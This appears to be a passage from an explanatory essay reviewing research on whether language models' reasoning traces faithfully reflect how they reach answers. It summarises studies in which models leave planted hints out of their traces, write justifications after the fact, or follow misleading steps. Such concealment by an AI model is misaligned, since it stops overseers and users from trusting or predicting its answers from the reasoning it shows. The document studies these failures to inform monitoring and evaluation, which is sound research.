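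The low rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, which is higher than the rate of contradictions for the last four models in the table. Removing ambiguous questions had already lowered the range of contradiction rates from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions to 0.04–13.5%. The lowest rate is also partly due to unclear answers. With 1,024 tokens of thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear answer at least once in ten attempts on 27% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of contradictory pairs rose to 0.25%.

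Not every contradiction counts against the model's pattern of inference. In about half of the contradictory pairs, the model kept the same kind of argument but changed the facts, for example by giving a film a different release date. It may still have accepted that comparing release dates shows which film came out later. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models chose facts to fit an answer they were already biased towards, though they grant that a question's wording may affect which facts a model recalls. In about another 18% of pairs, the model kept its facts but changed its argument. Those cases, like the one about the river, are direct evidence that the model doesn't apply its stated reason to a similar question.

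The shop can easily run this test by asking the model whether a customer can still return a lamp on 2 April and, separately, whether 2 April is too late. If the model answers yes to both, the shop shouldn't rely on either explanation. But consistent answers don't show that the model follows its stated reasons, since it could reach both by the same shortcut. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that traces are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for confirming good ones. Mayne and colleagues add that better models make fewer such errors, so the test becomes less informative as models improve.

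The model can also write the changed question itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own verdict on it, then had them judge the edited text. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models first had to name the evidence for their verdict, their edits matched human reasons better but changed the verdict less often.

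### Training models to give reasons that predict

Developers could reward a model for writing reasons that predict its answers. Hase and Potts (2026) tried this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, mainly with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A second model read the first model's reasoning trace for one question and predicted its answer to a changed version of that question. If the prediction was right, training made traces like that one more likely. If it was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace, up to ten times, until the second model could predict the answer, and was then trained on the rewritten trace.

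One version of the training used questions with a planted hint about the answer. After this training, the traces were much better at showing whether the hint had changed the answer. They improved by about 35 points on a score that also penalises traces for wrongly stating that it had.

The other version is closer to what the shop needs. It used ordinary changed questions. A language model wrote them by, for example, replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the predictor's own answer differed from the trained model's, so the predictor couldn't succeed just by giving its own answer.

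Here the improvement was about 2 points at most. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, access to the trace raised the predictor's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and by 2.4 points afterwards. On questions about justice, this gain went from 1.5 to 3 points. Accuracy also rose on everyday moral judgements and legal questions, but only because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the trace. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the training didn't help.

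The training usually lowered the model's accuracy on the tasks themselves by 1 or 2 points. Training on planted hints did not improve the traces for ordinary changed questions, or vice versa. For hints against an answer, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. A developer's report that a model's traces have become more predictive therefore doesn't show that they will predict its answers about returns, so the shop still has to write its own changed questions.

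## Testing whether the reasoning produced the answer

A method that a model writes out but doesn't use is a poor guide to its next answer. A customer who bought a lamp on 3 March can rely on a correct count of the days, however the model reached its answer. But the shop also needs to predict the model's other answers, and the written count is little help with that if the model actually went to the same date in the next month and subtracted a day.

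Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, describe this as a difference between justification and causation. Someone who has to show their work for 4 + 7 may simply remember the answer and write the steps afterwards, so the steps justify 11 without having caused it. In a trustworthy explanation, as when someone works through 204 + 597 on paper, each step does both. (Boghossian's taking condition has a similar causal part, since the thinker must draw the conclusion *because* the premises seem to support it.)

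Changing the question tests a model's reasons only on cases someone thinks to try. A shop that knew about the shortcut would know to try months of different lengths. To find out what produced an answer, researchers have planted a cause and looked for it in the trace, altered the trace, and examined or altered the model's internal states.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues began the work on hints with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added hints to prompts to push models towards a particular answer, for example by making (A) the right option in every worked example. The models rarely mentioned the hints in their traces, even when the hints changed their answers. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simplest causal account, in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. If the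 hint changes the answer and nothing in the trace reflects it, the hint must have affected the answer in some other way. Contradictory answers to reversed questions can also expose a hidden influence, but with a hint the tester knows in advance what the influence is.

In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding hints about the answer to questions and checking whether the models' stated reasoning mentioned them. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favoured an option, others put the answer in made-up data about the question, and others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were, on average, substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it.

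Anthropic then trained a version of Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its traces and so mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of their traces.

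Anthropic illustrates the problem with a question about which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases the risk of cancer. A hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. A doctor who checks the argument can find the false premises, so the guarantee reading still works. But anyone who takes the argument as the model's view would expect the model to choose fish again without the hint, when it may well choose another answer.

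Anthropic lists several limits of its experiments, including that they used multiple-choice quizzes and that the questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning. It might be much harder for a model to omit something it has to work out in writing.

### Clues that the model has to work out

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this possibility in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models maths problems they had failed on all ten previous attempts, and included a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

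METR's 131 clues ranged from trivial to complex. One complex clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. METR estimated how likely each model was to solve each clue without writing anything. It called a clue trivial if this probability was at least 99%, and said the clue required a trace if it was at most 1%. The three hints METR had copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model.

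METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the model needed a reasoning trace to use. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its steps nor mentioning the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors.

This result depends on what METR calls *relaxed* faithfulness, which requires the trace to contain every major step or acknowledge the clue. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", the model might write that it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then wonder what 16 plus 7 is, and answer 23. This trace passes the relaxed standard because it contains the whole calculation, but it fails the *strict* standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. The models weren't reliably faithful by the strict standard, even with complex clues.

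The relaxed standard is right for testing whether the written steps produced the answer. It is less suitable for predicting the next answer, because a reader who believes in the dream won't know that the model needs a clue. Still, METR found that a reader can usually tell when the model has used one. OpenAI's o3 was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and passed 96.2% of those in which the model had solved the problem itself. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.993/0.038, or about 26. If one answer in a hundred came from a clue, a flag would raise that probability from 1% to about 21%.

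The problems probably made the detector's task easier, since a correct answer stands out when it has nothing to do with the failed attempts before it. METR also needed an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

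Users can adapt METR's idea by turning reasoning off and asking a model several times for only the answer. If the model usually fails this way but succeeds when it writes a reasoning trace, writing the trace probably contributed to the answer. If it succeeds either way, as it probably would with 70 × 15 ÷ 3, the trace may be a by-product.

### Leaving out a cause and misreporting it

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a reply to Barez and colleagues, raises a more basic objection to hint experiments. A model performs many computations in parallel, and any short description has to leave most of them out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false.

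Zaman and Srivastava tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it. They took 128 samples per question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion and *k* was 16, this probability was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was in made-up data or in black squares next to the right options, increasing *k* barely raised the probability.

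They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, but the rise to 0.9 is weak support for this. If every trace independently mentions the hint with probability *p*, at least one of sixteen does so with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

which reaches 0.9 when *p* is only about 0.13. A user who has one trace would still be missing the hint 87% of the time.

Their other experiment is more informative. They combined questions and traces from different runs to separate two ways in which a hint can affect an answer:

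- direct effect = p(hinted answer | question with hint, trace written without it) − p(hinted answer | plain question, same trace)
- indirect effect = p(hinted answer | plain question, trace written with hint) − p(hinted answer | plain question, trace written without it)

Although the traces in this experiment never mentioned the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task when the hint was the professor's opinion. The direct effect was generally larger when the made-up data gave the answer outright, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was the subtler black squares.

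So a hint can lead a model to write arguments for the hinted option, and those arguments can then make the model more likely to choose it. But this doesn't justify the endorsed-pattern reading, because the model wrote those arguments under the professor's influence and might write different ones without it. A trace that omits this influence can mislead a reader about the next case as badly as a trace that contains a falsehood.

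### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The rates in these studies also depend on the method used to decide whether a trace mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open reasoning models had switched to a wrong answer because of a hint. Three classifiers then judged the same traces. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed the traces that matched no pattern to a panel of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

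| Model | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models with the panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. All three rates for DeepSeek-R1 are far above Anthropic's 39%. The gap can't all be due to the classifier, since the prompts and the model version also differed.

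The classifiers disagreed most about hints in the form of someone's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of these traces as faithful, while Claude counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the panel method counted the trace as faithful, and in 2 cases only Claude did. A trace can note that the user favours option B and then argue for B as if the user's opinion had played no part.

Young doesn't call any of the classifiers correct. Claude judged whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. This is the better criterion for predicting the model's next answer, because a model can mention a hint without relying on it. But Claude, like the other classifiers, had only the text, so it couldn't determine whether the model had actually relied on the hint.

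### Altering the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes into them or replaced them with dots, then checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Sometimes these changes lowered accuracy, so at least some of the text affected the answer. In other cases, larger models' answers did not depend on their traces.

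The result can depend on how researchers alter the trace. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested two alterations on five small models and four sets of yes-or-no questions. When they replaced the trace with dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When they rewrote the trace to support the wrong answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed for every model. The models evidently didn't need a trace to spot an anachronism, but they often followed a misleading one.

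Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that damage to a trace can change the answer simply because the model copies the answer stated at the end. Worked solutions in standard maths tests usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed just the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so most of the original drop came from changing that line.

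Garcia then left the working intact and changed only the answer line. In the dosing example, the solution would correctly calculate 350 mg but end with "The answer is 360 mg". Models with about 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line so consistently that their accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero. Larger models followed it less often. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1%.

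These models were reading finished solutions. In a separate test of models writing their own traces, Garcia found that fewer than 5% of the answers were fixed early. A model may therefore use its steps to work out the answer and then copy it from its last line. Garcia recommends that anyone running such tests first check whether the model can answer from the question alone, note where the solution states its answer, and corrupt every part of the solution rather than just one.

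### Training on the wrong traces

A trace may also help a model for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a search algorithm that always explores next the cell with the lowest

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and *h* is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Every line in such a trace records a cell and its costs, so a program can check whether the trace is valid.

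Models trained on correct traces often found a correct path after writing an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on data that paired each maze with a trace from another maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on an unfamiliar kind of maze. Further training that rewarded correct paths improved the paths but not the validity of the traces.

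The models with irrelevant traces were trained on them from the beginning. Quanta Magazine describes the experiment as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones, which makes it sound as though a finished model had ignored a change in its reasoning. The result shows that a trace doesn't need to make sense to be useful, but a model trained on meaningful traces may still use their meaning.

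In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that people shouldn't read traces as a model's thoughts unless the question and the trace lead to the solution in some logical way. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1 writing "aha" in the middle of a trace. A person might write this after a sudden insight, but in a trace it only adds one word to the input for the model's next step. This is a good reason not to treat "aha" as a sign of progress, but a weaker reason to disregard a line such as "70 × 15 = 1,050", which adds a number that the next line depends on.

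### When the answer settles

Researchers can also stop a trace after each sentence and make the model answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with small reasoning models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point on only 32% of the questions. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. The tasks included choosing a software tool, where the answers almost never changed, and multiple-choice questions, where about half changed.

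If the answer is the same before and after the trace, the trace may not have been necessary. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore kept only traces that helped. They left out questions that the model could answer correctly without a trace, and required the full trace to raise its confidence by at least 0.5. They then measured the probability *p*ᵢ that the model gave its preferred answer after sentence *i*, and looked for the largest jump:

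Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

They call the sentence with the largest jump the *commitment boundary*. Here is an invented trace with invented probabilities:

| Sentence | Confidence afterwards | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| (no trace) | 0.10 | |
| The patient weighs 70 kg. | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| The rule is 15 mg per kilogram per day, in three doses. | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| That makes 1,050 mg a day, or 350 mg per dose. | 0.85 | 0.65 |
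| Wait, let me check the units. | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The units are right, so the answer is 350 mg. | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The boundary is the third sentence, and the check that follows has almost no effect on the answer. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Depending on the task, the boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace for Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. In many traces, the model held other answers with some confidence before the boundary and then dropped them. After the boundary, it often wrote that it was hesitating or rechecking, but its answer stayed the same.

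To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. In the first test they had cut off the rest of the trace, so the model had only the damaged part to work from, while in the second it still had the intact earlier steps. The decisive sentence may also often be the first to state the answer, in which case the model did much of the reasoning in the sentences before it.

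Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer. These steps can still be useful as checks, since a check should change the answer only if it finds a mistake. When the researchers changed half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so that part of the trace could affect the answer.

### Reading and steering internal states

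Cox and colleagues looked for the answer in the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, before the trace had begun. They averaged the states for the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. This gave them a direction in the space of possible internal states. The more closely the state for a new question points in this direction, the more likely the model should be to answer "yes".

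They measured how well this worked by the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scored higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was at least 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, between 0.81 and 0.96 for sports, and only between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. Traces also helped most on logical deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This fits METR's point that models rely on a trace more when the task requires one.

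A prediction doesn't show that the state caused the answer, so Cox and colleagues also pushed the internal state along this direction while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. They had GPT-5-mini examine traces that now led to wrong answers, and describe two main ways in which the reasoning failed:

- *Confabulation*: the model invents a false premise that supports the answer. On a question about Lionel Messi, for example, a trace that had been correct before now called him a basketball player.
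- *Non-entailment*: the premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

In the terms of logic, a confabulated argument is valid but unsound, and an argument with non-entailment is invalid. Anyone who checks the steps and the premises can catch either one, so neither is a special threat to the guarantee reading. They affect the endorsed-pattern reading differently. After a confabulation, the reader may be right that the model accepts the form of inference, but wrong to expect the same premise next time. After a non-entailment, the answer doesn't even come from the pattern in the trace. (Some traces had both faults, more often when the push was stronger.)

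Cox and colleagues kept pushing the model until it gave its final answer, so part of the effect may come from making it write a different last word rather than from changing an earlier decision. The non-entailment cases would look the same either way, so the interpretation isn't settled. Answers they could predict in advance also weren't always fixed. On the anachronism questions, their predictions were almost perfect, but the misleading traces still changed more than half of the answers.

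All five models were small and had no special training in reasoning. Cox and colleagues also tried one reasoning model and had some success predicting its answer but little success changing it. These experiments require access to a model's internal numbers, which researchers don't have for the leading commercial models. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's earlier results critical of AI reasoning came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Those results were about whether models could solve puzzles, but the age and size of the models are a fair concern in these experiments too.

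### When the test changes the model's method

Kang and colleagues raise a problem that affects many of these experiments. They had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers step by step. For 111 + 435, it wrote 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed a digit in one step, for instance turning 511 + 30 into 611 + 30, and checked whether the model's next number changed to match. On average, it did so only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the altered final sum, it gave the original about half the time.

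On the usual interpretation, most of the written steps weren't doing the work. But when Kang and colleagues let the model continue after the change, it usually noticed. In a sample of 60 continuations that they labelled by hand:

- 44 pointed out the error and corrected it.
- 2 carried the error through to a wrong answer.
- 6 added an odd extra step that made the altered number fit the right answer.
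- 8 continued from the error but then gave the right answer anyway.

The last two groups look like post-hoc reasoning. The 44 corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have spotted the mistake by checking the line itself or by noticing that the line no longer fitted an answer it already had.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model ordinarily relied on its steps but stopped when one looked wrong. They tested this by controlling *attention*, the part of the model that determines how much it draws on each earlier token. They altered one number in the steps and made the model use attention patterns from additions without errors. The next number then matched the altered one 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the model could adjust its attention freely and 14.7% when it used attention patterns from other altered runs.

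The simple test would therefore have greatly underestimated how much the model normally relied on its written numbers for this step. The higher figure isn't necessarily the true one, because fixing the attention is also an intervention and might make the model use a number it would normally ignore. The experiment covers one step in simple additions, and Kang and colleagues saw similar but mostly weaker effects in a few others.

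The finding weakens the case against traces when that case rests on a model's failure to follow an altered step. A bookkeeper who finds a wrong figure in the ledger may recalculate it from the receipts and still normally rely on the ledger. The dots in Cox and colleagues' experiment contain no false step to notice, though they too put the model in an unusual situation. Changing the question avoids the problem because it leaves the model's trace alone. This can't show what produced the first answer, but it lets the shop see what the model does with a lamp bought on 3 April.
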